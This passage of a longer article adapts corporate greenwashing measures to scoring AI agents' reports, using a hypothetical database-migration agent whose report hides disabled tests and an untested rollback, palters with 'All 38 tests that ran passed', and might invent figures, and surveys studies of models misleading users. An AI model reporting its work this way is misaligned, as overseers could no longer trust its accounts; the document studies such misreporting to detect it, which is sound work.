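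A simple remedy, untested on AI outputs, is to publish, alongside the score, the share of total importance that the report omits. This share is 70% for Report A, 100% for Report B, 30% for Report C and 0% for a complete report. It shows how much the manager is missing, while the selective disclosure magnitude indicates whether the report's apparent thoroughness is likely to hide the gap.

An evaluator who penalises silence has to check its cause. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) scored AI models' answers to medical questions for omission harm, from 0 for an answer that gives the user a workable way forward to 4 for a complete refusal to engage or a blank answer. Gringras gave each model the same medical problems in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor.

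OpenAI's GPT-5.2, like the other models, had worse omissions for patients than for doctors once Gringras excluded blank answers. It had returned no text for a third of the doctors' versions, which made it appear to omit more for doctors. Almost all of the blank answers had hit a limit on output length.

### Hidden prices and unchecked figures

Lublóy and colleagues found 11 studies that use the selective disclosure magnitude, all with Trucost's data. Trucost does not publish the details of its damage model, and it chooses the relevant indicators partly by expert judgement, which outsiders can't inspect. This makes it hard for them to find out how much a company's score depends on a disputed price.

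In one of Marquis and Toffel's examples, a company's two relevant indicators are arsenic, which causes $700,000 of damage, and greenhouse gases, which cause $300,000. The company discloses only the greenhouse gases and scores 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. If the damage from greenhouse gases were valued at $93 a ton instead of $31, it would total $900,000 and the score would be −0.06. The same report would then rate as slightly better than neutral instead of selective.

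Trucost also checks only whether a figure exists, not whether it is accurate. A company that reported half of its arsenic emissions would get full credit for disclosing them. Similarly, if the migration agent added the false claim "I tested the rollback successfully", a careless evaluator would count F3 as disclosed and lower Report A's score from +0.40 to +0.35. An evaluator with an activity log can remove false statements before counting disclosures.

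Lublóy and colleagues consider the measure's most serious weakness to be that it ignores performance. If a company halves every kind of pollution and reports on the same kinds as before, its disclosed and total damage both halve, so its score doesn't change. They prefer measures of decoupling for this reason.

The objection is weaker when the aim is to evaluate a report rather than the work it describes. A manager can judge the migration separately and wants to know whether the report represents it fairly. But because the weights are shares of a total, an agent that hides the worst of several trivial problems can score the same as one that hides a disaster. The evaluator should therefore also state how much harm the omitted facts involve, for instance in dollars or affected customers.

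### Using materiality instead of damage

Lublóy and colleagues describe an alternative by Choi and colleagues (2023) that replaces damage costs with financial materiality, which is how much a fact matters to a company's finances and therefore to its investors. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) identifies the material topics for each industry. Choi and colleagues calculate what percentage of a company's Bloomberg disclosure score concerns these topics. The score measures how much environmental, social and governance information the company discloses.

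They then standardise both figures, expressing each as a distance from the sample average, and treat the mismatch between them as a sign of greenwashing. A company looks suspicious if it discloses a lot but little of it is material.

With SASB's lists, researchers don't have to trust a secret damage model, but they still have to match the topics to Bloomberg's indicators, which is complicated. The bigger drawback is that the lists are based on financial materiality, which can differ from harm. If a factory poisons a river and the company never has to pay for it, the pollution may not matter much to investors.

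In the migration example, the manager could mark F1 to F3 as material and the rest as immaterial. None of the seven facts that Report A discloses would be material, compared with all three in Report C. Report B discloses nothing, so its percentage would be undefined. Marking ten facts yes or no is much quicker than dividing 100 points among them, but a yes-or-no mark treats the duplicate records and the untested rollback as equally important. Standardising the figures would also require many reports on similar tasks, since an average of three reports means little.

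### How studies grade omissions in AI outputs

Medical researchers have gone furthest in grading AI omissions by severity, with the aim of protecting patients. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 450 notes from the transcripts of 25 medical consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript and marked any clinically relevant sentences the note left out. They called an omission major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

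The notes omitted 1,712 relevant sentences, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. The doctors also found 191 hallucinations (statements the transcript did not support), and 84 of them (44%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so an evaluator who looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

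Grading omissions also gives a better picture of improvement. In one series of experiments, changes to GPT-4's instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54. An unweighted count would show a 72% fall but not that all the major omissions had gone. However, the researchers refined the instructions on the same 25 transcripts, so the model might not do as well on new consultations. GPT-4 is also an old model.

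A low average severity can be misleading. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A few omissions could still cause most of the harm, as in the migration example, where three of the ten facts carry 70% of the weight.

Serious omissions may also cluster where they could do the most harm. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that omissions in AI answers about mental health were concentrated in conversations about crises and suicidal thoughts. It recommends checklists that focus on safety information instead of general usefulness.

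Some researchers use an LLM judge to grade the severity of omissions. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) includes a judge that gives the omissions in an answer a single overall score from 1 to 10. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) has a model list each omission separately and label its potential harm from "none" to "high". Separate labels are more useful because a person can see and challenge the label for each missing fact. In both cases, however, the model rates importance after it has read the answer.

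The grades can also be very unstable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was only 0.177, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 in a second test, where two models used written definitions of "critical", "supporting" and "peripheral". That test used a different pair of models and a larger set of details, so the definitions may not explain all of the increase.

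Two clinicians later applied the same definitions to 32 findings from real AI-written notes. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 cases and never differed by more than one level. This is encouraging, but grades can agree and still be too harsh. Fox and colleagues found that the models graded more severely with the definitions than without them.

### Who should set the weights for an AI output

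Whoever will act on the output is usually the best person to set the weights. For the migration report, that is the manager. For a summary of medical records, it is a clinician who treats such patients, and for financial advice it is the user, perhaps with an expert's help. The agent that wrote the report shouldn't set them, because it could give low weights to whatever it left out.

Experts are expensive, so Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learned the weights from what clinicians had included in past summaries. They used an LLM to label which sentences in the patient notes from 5,000 hospital admissions were included in the clinicians' summaries. They then trained a model on these labels to predict how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence in a new record. The system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and uses an LLM to find any that an AI-written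 summary doesn't cover.

Lin and colleagues compared this approach with a system in which an LLM judged importance directly, using 25 admissions. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggested omissions from each system per admission, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained model, compared with 3.3 from the LLM. Requiring only one clinician to agree is a lenient standard, but it applied equally to both systems.

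A model trained on past reports can also learn what people habitually leave out. Fox and colleagues checked 53 clinician-written notes from a public collection against transcripts of the consultations and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy overall. These notes differ from Lin and colleagues' hospital summaries, but the same risk applies. If software engineers rarely mention disabled tests in their reports, a model trained on those reports would give disabled tests a low weight.

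An evaluator could instead weight each omitted fact by its effect on the decision. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier system, MED-OMIT, that weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. To adapt this to the migration, the evaluator could ask several managers whether they would deploy the software with and without knowing each fact. Adding one fact at a time to a bare report such as Report B would work better than removing one at a time from a complete report. With removal, a manager who didn't know about the duplicate records would still refuse to deploy because of the disabled tests, and vice versa, so neither fact would seem to matter.

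### Fixing the weights in advance

Evaluators should set the weights before seeing the output, for the same reason that the list should come first. Gringras did this in *IatroBench* by giving each medical scenario a weight when designing the test, from 1.0 for cases where caution was the right answer to 4.0 for emergencies where minutes matter. Three of the hypotheses Gringras tested held with and without the weights. That check is important because one physician chose all the weights, and critics who disagree with those choices can't attribute the three results to them.

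Omissions from an agent's report are also hard to weight in advance, because their importance depends on what happens during the task. Disabling 20 tests is worse than disabling two, and nobody knows the number beforehand. Trucost handles the equivalent problem by setting a price per ton and multiplying it by the number of tons. An evaluator could likewise set a weight of 12.5 points per disabled test before the agent starts, then multiply it by the number of disabled tests in the log.

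With two disabled tests, F2 gets 25 points. With six, it would get 75, and the total for the ten facts would rise to 150. Report A would then disclose only 20% of the importance, and its score would rise from +0.40 to +0.50. The evaluator should also set a small minimum weight for the item, since a manager would still want to know that the agent had disabled no tests.

If the evaluator prefers grades such as "critical", "supporting" and "peripheral", they also need to decide in advance how many points each grade is worth, because this affects the score even when everyone agrees on the grades. Suppose F1 to F3 are critical, F4 to F6 supporting and F7 to F10 peripheral. Report A scores +0.40 if the grades are worth 10, 3 and 1 points, but +0.17 if they are worth 3, 2 and 1.

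Two people should set the weights independently, using written definitions, and record them with a date before the agent runs. If they still disagree, the evaluator can publish the score under both sets of weights instead of averaging them. If a manager gives 45 points to F1–F3 and a colleague gives them 70, Report A's score would range from +0.15 to +0.40. Both sets of weights would show that the report is selective, but to different degrees.

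## Separating checkable statements from empty ones

Report A's selective disclosure magnitude depends heavily on whether its vague remarks count as disclosure. A person can judge such remarks by hand in one report, and researchers have trained language models to do this for thousands of company reports.

### From a report to a vague share

The best-known measure of this kind is the cheap talk index, which Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, applied to company annual reports. "Cheap talk" is an economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody. The software works in four steps:

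1. It splits the report into paragraphs and keeps those about climate.
2. It picks out the paragraphs that contain a commitment or an action, which means either a target for the future or something the company has already done.
3. It labels each of those paragraphs specific or non-specific. A specific paragraph gives "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" about, for example, a goal or an event.
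4. It calculates the share that are non-specific.

Cheap talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs / all commitment paragraphs

A company with 40 commitment paragraphs, 26 of them non-specific, scores 0.65. Using a share matters because a simple count would mostly pick out large emitters. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of 828 US-listed companies, found that larger and higher-emitting companies disclosed more commitments and actions than their peers.

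Huang and Huang's EM also measures the share of disclosure that is vague, but it counts items on a list. If a company repeats one empty promise on ten pages, EM counts it once and the cheap talk index counts it up to ten times. Because the index needs no list, it is easy to run on any report, but it also can't detect missing topics.

The index uses ClimateBERT, a language model that is small by current standards. Its developers trained an existing general-purpose model further on about two million paragraphs of climate text, half from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. This taught the model how people write about climate, but each step of the pipeline also needed expert-labelled examples. The *Dataset Card for climate_detection* lists 1,300 training examples and 400 test examples for the first step, and the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists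 1,000 and 320 for the third.

The same steps work on the migration reports, although nobody has tested the index on text like this. Report A makes seven claims, three of them vague, so its vague share is 43%, the same as its EM. Report B's only claim is vague, so its share is 100%, and Report C's is 0%. The order is sensible, but padding Report A with three precise statements about trivial matters, such as how many files the agent reformatted, would improve its score by cutting its vague share to 30%.

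The score also depends on whether the classifier labels whole paragraphs or single sentences. Report A is one paragraph with several precise details, so a paragraph-level classifier would probably label it specific, giving it a perfect score of 0. Scoring each sentence separately would avoid this, but ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* warns that the classifier may not perform well on sentences because it was trained on paragraphs.

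### What the cheap talk index found

Bingler and colleagues scored 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers about 1,500 large companies. The detailed results below come from their slides presenting the working paper.

Companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which issued voluntary reporting guidelines, had about 4 percentage points more cheap talk than others after controlling for companies' finances. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign in which investors press companies about their emissions, had about 4 points less. Announcing an emissions target that a third party would verify made no clear difference. A plausible explanation is that endorsing guidelines takes little effort, while investors who keep asking questions eventually get details. But the campaign chose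 its targets, so they may have differed from other companies to begin with.

The slides conclude that "cheap talkers increase emissions more", but in the regressions the index had no detectable relationship with changes in emissions over the whole period. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk did have faster growth in total emissions, which include those of their suppliers and customers. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the relationship was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis for those years.

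Companies with more negative environmental news also had a higher cheap talk index in the same year, as one would expect if they were using promises to repair their reputations. A higher index preceded more negative news the following year. Over the full period this link was weak enough to be chance (p = 0.08), but it was clearer from 2017 onwards. Poor management could produce both the vague promises and the bad press, so neither result shows that one causes the other.

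*Measuring climate credibility* (2026) found that climate talk in companies' prepared remarks and climate talk in their answers to questions related differently to later changes in emissions. More climate talk in the prepared remarks preceded more news coverage of greenwashing. But the paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish misleading claims from honest discussion of a difficult transition without the underlying sentences.

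### How reliable each step is

Calamai and colleagues surveyed 61 studies and consider the topic detection step effectively solved. ClimateBERT identified climate paragraphs with an F1 score of 99% on its own test data. F1 combines the share of climate paragraphs the model finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

Simple keyword methods typically reached about 80% of the performance of trained language models in the studies of climate topics that compared them. On one set of disclosures sorted by TCFD recommendation, a method based on word frequencies outperformed ClimateBERT. Topics are easy to identify because each has its own vocabulary, but vocabulary can also mislead. A ClimateBERT classifier labels a sentence about producing 10 million solar panels as climate-related, but not the same sentence about computers, although both only describe a company's output.

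A model that scores well on a test set can also score much worse on real reports, where relevant paragraphs are rare. Calamai and colleagues give the example of a model with an F1 of 90% on a test set that is half relevant. Suppose it finds 90% of relevant paragraphs and wrongly selects 10% of the others. In 1,000 real paragraphs, of which 50 are relevant, it would correctly select 45 and wrongly select 95, so its F1 would fall to 47%. An agent's report on one task largely avoids this problem, since nearly every sentence in it is relevant.

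Finding claims is harder than finding topics. Models identify environmental claims in company reports with an F1 of about 84%, but the people who labelled the examples agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on a separate set of marketing tweets was 0.82, perhaps because a tweet may be easier to understand on its own than a paragraph from a long report. For commitments and actions, ClimateBERT scored 81%, compared with 76% for an older method that only counts words.

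Classifying statements as specific or unspecific is the weakest step, and the index depends on it. ClimateBERT scored 77% on specificity, and the word-counting method scored 75%. The annotators' agreement was 0.17, which means that they disagreed 83% as often as they would have by labelling at random. Calamai and colleagues suspect that the task is badly defined. A larger model wouldn't fix that, because it would still learn from labels that other experts might have assigned differently.

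In the migration example, "I also reformatted the code" counts as specific because it names a definite action, but another coder could fairly call it vague because it doesn't say which files changed. Relabelling that one statement would raise Report A's vague share from 43% to 57%.

Errors also make companies look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of vague paragraphs and 80% of specific ones correctly. A company whose true vague share is 20% would score 32% on average, and one whose true share is 60% would score 56%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Researchers can still detect differences by averaging over thousands of reports, so the index is more useful for studying industries than for accusing a company. An agent's report with seven claims has too few to average in this way.

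Calamai and colleagues recommend defining specificity more objectively. An evaluator of an agent's report could check whether a claim names a file, a count, a measured result or an action that the log would record. Coders should agree more easily on this than on whether a claim is "specific", though someone would need to test that.

### Using a large language model to judge substance

*DeepGreen* replaces the trained classifiers with a general-purpose large language model. Its researchers applied it to the environmental sections of 9,369 annual reports that Chinese companies published for 2021 to 2023. The system splits each section into words and asks the model which are green terms. It then shows the model the text around each term and asks whether the company is using it symbolically or describing a substantive improvement. The final score is the substantive share:

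Green Implement = substantive terms / (substantive terms + symbolic terms)

This score is one minus a vague share, so Report A would score 0.57 and Report C would score 1. Companies that disclose nothing relevant get 0, the same as companies that write only slogans. The researchers gave a 0 to 625 of their 3,123 companies without running the system on them.

They tested the first stage on ten random samples of 100 words, using labels from several students with financial backgrounds as the correct answers. They compared four models and chose DeepSeek-V3.1, which was accurate and consistently confident. For the second stage, they used samples of 500 terms in context. The model's F1 reached 90% when it could retrieve information from the internet. Giving it longer passages from the report, rather than internet access, barely helped and made its most confident judgements less accurate.

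The two systems classified different units of text in different languages and were scored against different people's labels, so the 90% doesn't mean that *DeepGreen* has overcome the problem that held ClimateBERT to 77%. The 90% would also be less impressive if the students disagreed about what counts as substantive, because the model would be matching only one interpretation.

The researchers then checked their results against environmental penalties. They flagged a company for greenwashing if its text score, the substantive share, was above its industry's average and its environmental rating from an outside agency was below average. Flagged companies were about 6 percentage points more likely to receive a penalty in the same year, when roughly half of all companies received one. The rating, rather than the text score, may account for much of that difference, since poor environmental performers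 have more to be penalised for.

A company that writes only slogans has a substantive share of 0, so it can never count as greenwashing, however badly it performs. Contrary to the usual assumption about vague language, the flag identifies companies that sound concrete but perform poorly. Looking for such companies is reasonable, but the penalty result is therefore no evidence that vague reports are misleading.

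### Longer reports with less in them

*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Kim, 2026) summarises the largest recent study of how specific company reports are. Kim and four co-authors used large language models to score the sentences in more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 US companies, covering 1998 to 2023. They measured specificity, numerical evidence, bad news and "fluff", their word for promotional language.

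As more companies published sustainability reports, the average report became longer, less specific and fluffier. It also contained less numerical evidence, especially after 2015. Part of the change came from companies publishing thin first reports, but specificity and numerical content also fell among companies that had reported for years. The number of tables and figures grew over the same period, so some of the numbers may have moved from the text into tables. ECGI's *The Evolution of ESG Disclosure* describes a separate study that also found a slight fall in the proportion of specific information.

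ECGI reports that voluntary reporting frameworks seem to improve disclosure, but Kim and co-authors found mixed results. Companies that adopted the TCFD guidelines used less fluff and disclosed more bad news, while those that adopted the Global Reporting Initiative's standards published more tables but had fewer numbers in their text. Companies choose whether to adopt a framework, so the frameworks may not have caused either difference.

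Kim's explanation for the overall decline is that outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a report or adopted a named framework, and can criticise it if it hasn't. They find it much harder to agree on whether the contents are good enough. Companies therefore did what was easy to verify and stalled on the rest.

Instructions for AI agents could have the same problem. An agent told to "report on testing" can comply by writing "I tested the software thoroughly." It has much less room for an empty answer if it must state how many tests ran, how many failed and how many it disabled.

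### Grading claims by the evidence offered

A claim can be specific and still give the reader no reason to believe it, so another approach is to grade the evidence the writer offers. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) did this for prominent claims, including those by technology companies, that AI will help the climate. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic research, 38% relied on weaker sources such as corporate websites, and 36% cited nothing.

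Campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, published the analysis, which argues strongly against the current expansion of data centres, so Joshi's selection of claims and grading method are worth checking carefully. The campaign groups' involvement doesn't make the percentages wrong. Critics can also repeat this kind of grading more easily than a judgement about vagueness, because two people can usually agree on whether a claim cites a journal article.

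The grades don't show whether the cited research supports the claim, or whether a claim without a citation is false. The first limitation matters because Joshi also found that most of the claimed benefits came from "traditional" AI, such as software that classifies images, while most of the climate damage will come from consumer generative tools such as chatbots. Joshi found no case in which those tools had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Good evidence for the benefits of traditional AI can therefore make generative tools look better than they are.

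An evaluator could adapt evidence grades to agents' reports. The proposed scale below uses the migration tests as its example.

| Grade | What the report offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing checkable | "Testing went well." |
| 1 | A checkable claim without evidence | "All 38 tests that ran passed." |
| 2 | A checkable claim and the agent's own notes | The same sentence, with a link to a summary the agent wrote |
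| 3 | A checkable claim and an independent record | The same sentence, with a link to the test software's output |

Grade 2 is like a company citing its own website. All seven claims in Report A would get 0 or 1. If the agent had had to reach grade 3, the manager could have followed the link and found a list of 40 tests with two disabled. Requiring evidence can therefore sometimes expose an omission that readers can't see from the wording. It wouldn't expose the untested rollback, because Report A contains no claim about the rollback that would need evidence.

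### Vague language in AI answers

*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues, is the closest AI researchers have come to this kind of classification. Only two of its four categories, empty rhetoric and weasel words, match symbolic statements. Empty rhetoric sounds good but adds no information, and weasel words make a claim too vague for anyone to hold the speaker to it.

A specificity score could also rate statements in the other two categories highly. An unverified claim can be precise, and it resembles the 36% of climate claims for which Joshi found no evidence. The palter in Report A, "All 38 tests that ran passed", would score well because it contains an exact number.

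| Category | Closest greenwashing concept | Would a vague share catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Symbolic statement | Yes |
| Weasel words | Symbolic statement | Usually |
| Unverified claim | Claim without evidence | Only if it is also vague |
| Paltering | Selective disclosure | No |

Liang and colleagues tested the categories on shopping advice, political questions and a set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI assistant. Weasel words were the most common category in political answers. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering especially increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

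Training on human feedback made the models' language more misleading overall, but the shopping experiment shows that vagueness was only part of the problem. After training, the assistant usually claimed that a product had the feature a shopper wanted, even when it had no information about that feature. Such a claim is definite and checkable, so it would score better than "this product may suit your needs" on a measure of the share of statements that are vague.

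The Bullshit Index, which doesn't depend on wording, also rose after the training. Calculating it requires the model's own probabilities for many statements, so someone who has only a finished report can't use it. They can still count the report's vague claims.

Human raters agreed on the categories about as poorly as they did on specificity labels, so the categories share those labels' main weakness. The LLM judge matched the majority of raters more closely, but this is limited reassurance because a majority exists even when the vote is close. An evaluator who uses these categories should publish the individual labels so that readers can see which cases were borderline.

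### Why precise details prove less when an AI writes them

Researchers treat specific statements in company reports as a good sign partly because they take work to produce and are risky to fake. To report its emissions honestly, a company has to measure them, and if it invents the figure, it risks fines, lawsuits and exposure by employees who know the truth. Companies sometimes lie anyway, but a precise figure usually means that someone measured the emissions.

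A language model can write "12,417 records" as easily as "many records", whether or not it has counted them. The fictitious 10% reduction in Chuang and colleagues' experiment was this kind of detail. An AI system's operator may be liable for a false figure, but the model itself faces no penalty for producing one. A precise detail in an AI output can therefore be checked, but it is only weak evidence that anybody has measured anything.

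Readers may favor an answer because it looks precise. Calamai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people compared ChatClimate, a chatbot that cites sources down to the page number, with a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't. The raters were supposed to judge accuracy, but they could have picked the better answer by looking for page numbers. Calamai and colleagues raise this as a risk in the design but don't show that it happened. The same risk applies when an LLM judge scores a report without access to its source record.

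Suppose the migration agent replaced "runs noticeably faster" with the invented claim "run time fell by 70%". Report A's vague share would drop from 43% to 29%, even though run time actually fell by 37.5%, from 40 minutes to 25. A developer who trained agents to lower their vague share would reward the invented figure as much as the real one.

An evaluator can fix this by checking every specific claim against the source record and giving credit only for those it confirms. Report A has four confirmed claims out of seven, or 57%. Inventing the 70% figure would leave that share unchanged, while reporting the real run times would raise it to 71%. The evaluator should also list false claims separately, since a manager would want to know about a fabrication even if the share were high. Checking would still give credit for "All 38 tests that ran passed," which is true but omits whether any tests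 were skipped.

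## Measuring tone, readability and emphasis

Spin can mislead readers even when a report leaves nothing out. Researchers who study company reports look for it with word lists, readability formulas, and counts of photographs and graphs. These measures are easy to apply and don't require a list of facts the report should contain. But a text's style depends on many things besides an attempt to mislead, especially when a language model wrote it.

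### Scoring two sentences by hand

The simplest tone score uses one list of positive words and one of negative words:

Net tone = (positive words − negative words) / total words

Readability formulas ignore meaning and count the lengths of words and sentences. On Flesch Reading Ease, a higher score means an easier text:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

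The Gunning Fog index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text. It counts words of three or more syllables as complex:

Fog = 0.4 × (words / sentences + 100 × complex words / words)

Suppose the migration agent could describe the disabled tests in either of two ways.

| | "Two tests failed, so I turned them off." | "I achieved excellent stability by deactivating two unreliable tests." |
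|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 9 |
| Syllables | 8 | 23 |
| Complex words | 0 | 4 |
| Positive words | 0 | 3 (achieved, excellent, stability) |
| Negative words | 1 (failed) | 1 (unreliable) |
| Net tone | −12.5% | +22.2% |
| Flesch | 114.1 | −18.5 |
| Fog | 3.2 | 21.4 |

Single sentences give extreme scores, but here all three measures differ in the direction expected for a more misleading sentence. The second sentence is more positive and harder to read, and it is more misleading because it attributes the failures to the tests themselves.

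The measures are less convincing on whole reports. If the word list counts "faster", "passed", "improved" and "modernised" as positive and "failed" and "disabled" as negative, Report A's net tone is +11% and Report C's is −9%. Report C sounds negative because it contains only bad news. An agent whose migration had gone perfectly could honestly write a report as positive as Report A.

Report A is also harder to read than Report C, with a Flesch score of 47 against 73 (counting the syllables in numbers as they are read aloud). Much of the gap comes from a few long words. Replacing "documentation" with "notes" and "dependencies" with "tools" would raise Report A's score to 64 without giving the manager any new information.

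### What style reveals about companies

Cho, Roberts and Patten (2010), in *The language of US corporate environmental disclosure*, used a program called DICTION to score the environmental passages in US companies' annual reports. They expected companies with worse environmental performance to sound more optimistic and less certain, and found both. Optimism makes a poor record look better, and uncertain wording avoids commitments that readers could hold the company to. But the study compared different companies, so it can't show that managers chose the words to mislead.

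Gorovaia and Makrominas compared companies' reports with their records of penalties for environmental violations. According to *Greenwashing in Sustainability Reporting* (2025), a review of 88 studies, they found that violators published longer, more positive and less readable reports, with more environmental information. This is better evidence than a link with an environmental rating because a penalty is an official finding, though it is about pollution rather than the report. A company that has just paid a fine has more to explain, which could make an honest report longer and harder to read.

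Other studies in the review had conflicting results. Fisher and colleagues found no evidence that companies used tone to obscure their performance, and saw the opposite pattern. Nazari and colleagues found that poor performers wrote shorter reports, whereas Martínez-Ferrero and colleagues found that they wrote longer ones. Both studies found that poor performers' reports were less readable, but Conrad and Holtbrügge found that companies whose words did not match their actions used less complex language. Certainty also has no consistent interpretation, since the poor performers in Cho, Roberts and Patten's study sounded less certain, while the violators in Gorovaia and Makrominas's study sounded more assertive.

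Some researchers try to allow for companies that have good reason to be positive. In a study of French companies described in the review, Hamza and Jarboui split tone into a normal part, which reflects neutral description, and an abnormal part, which they treat as a sign that managers are shaping the message. The result depends on how well the researchers can predict the tone of a normal report.

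Oppong-Tawiah and Webster (2023) combined several linguistic cues to measure how far companies' tweets were from an ideal truthful profile and an ideal deceptive one. In a simplified version with two cues, detail and emotion, the truthful ideal might be (1, 0) and the deceptive ideal (0, 1). A text that scores (0.2, 0.5) looks deceptive because it is closer to the deceptive ideal (a distance of 0.54) than to the truthful one (0.94).

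The method failed on a tweet that only invited people to read a web page. A short invitation has no room for detail and makes no claim that could be deceptive. Short status messages from AI agents would probably cause the same problem. Calamai and colleagues found that nobody had validated indicators such as overly positive sentiment or rhetorical cues against real cases of greenwashing.

### Order, photographs and graphs

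The order of facts matters because readers may stop early or give more weight to what comes first. In medical research, misleading reporting of results is called spin, and *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) lists changing the order of a trial's primary and secondary outcomes as one form of it, along with omitting an outcome that didn't confirm the hypothesis or adding one that did. Manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that didn't confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

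Researchers have also counted pictures. Hrasky found that more sustainable companies used fewer photographs and relied more on graphs of measurable results, according to the review of 88 studies. Graphs can mislead too, so other researchers check whether a company mostly graphs favourable trends and whether its graphs distort the data. If emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 90 and a bar chart's vertical axis starts at 80, the bar shrinks by half even though emissions fell by only 10%. This check would work equally well on a chart in an AI agent's report, as long as the evaluator has the underlying numbers.

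### How companies adapt

Companies can change their wording once they know someone is scoring it. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao et al., 2023) found that firms expecting software to read their filings avoided words that a widely used list scores as negative. The migration agent could do the same by writing "Two tests did not pass, so I turned them off." A simple word list would count "pass" as positive despite the negation. The net tone would rise from −12.5% to +10%, although the sentence reports the same fact just as plainly.

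Regulation can also shift the baseline for tone scores. *The Verbal Tone in Mandatory Environmental Disclosures* found that US companies' environmental disclosures scored higher on "realism" and "certainty" after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2010. Companies may have started to give firmer information or only adopted firmer language. Either way, a threshold based on older reports would have become unreliable.

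### Why raw style scores carry over badly to AI outputs

Tone and readability measures work only if a company with something to hide writes differently from one without. An AI model's style comes largely from its training and prompt, so the model may write in the same upbeat way whether the news is good or bad. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without an experiment, that training on human ratings rewards confident and polished answers over admissions of uncertainty.

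AI has already changed how scientific papers sound. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) found that the strength of rhetoric in a sample of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference rose sharply after 2023, and attributed most of the rise to AI writing assistance. An evaluator who used older human writing as the standard would flag many newer texts just because a model had helped write them.

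Low readability is also a poor warning sign of misleading text. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries of scientific papers can be harder to read than the original abstracts. Compressing a paper into one sentence is enough to explain this, even with no intent to hide bad results.

Subject matter also affects the scores. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different academic fields. Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences, perhaps because a mathematical proof needs less hedging than a study of human behaviour. A confident summary of a proof may therefore be more faithful than a cautious one.

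Models can also be too cautious. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite paragraphs from papers published online before ChatGPT's release, then counted qualifications that the material given to the model didn't support. In paragraphs analysing results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra included 1.30 of these per 100 words when asked to make the text hold up under peer review, compared with 0.04 in the originals. When asked only to polish the text, it added essentially none.

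Some of this caution was useful. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that the claims it retracted were mostly overstatements. Most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant. AI reviewers still gave the qualified versions higher scores, while human readers in a small study found them harder to read. A score that rewarded hedging would therefore have rated the same model very differently depending on the request, and credited it for caution that readers didn't need.

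### Giving a model the same facts twice

A better design is to keep the facts fixed, change the incentive or the prompt, and compare the outputs. Any difference beyond random variation must come from that change, so a model's usual verbosity or cheerfulness largely cancels out.

Qiu and colleagues built a scale of claim strength by varying the style of abstracts while keeping the facts fixed. They extracted the methods and results from each paper and had a language model write 30 abstracts from them, in styles from very cautious to very bold. An LLM judge compared pairs of abstracts and chose the one with the stronger claims. The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method. If two styles have strengths of 3 and 1, the first should win 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%, of their comparisons.

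The real abstract's position on this scale shows how boldly its authors wrote, given their results. The papers' ranking hardly depended on which styles the researchers used. When they split the 30 styles into two random halves, the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.89. Papers with bolder abstracts also received more citations and media attention, even after the researchers controlled for peer reviewers' assessments.

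*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) directly tests whether incentives change how models present facts. Each of its 160 scenarios involves someone deciding, for example, whether to buy a financial product, and gives the model three favourable and three unfavourable facts. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another for an institution with a goal, such as persuading more people to buy. The goal prompt contains no instruction to hide anything.

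The researchers scored five features of each summary:

- **Selection:** the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones.
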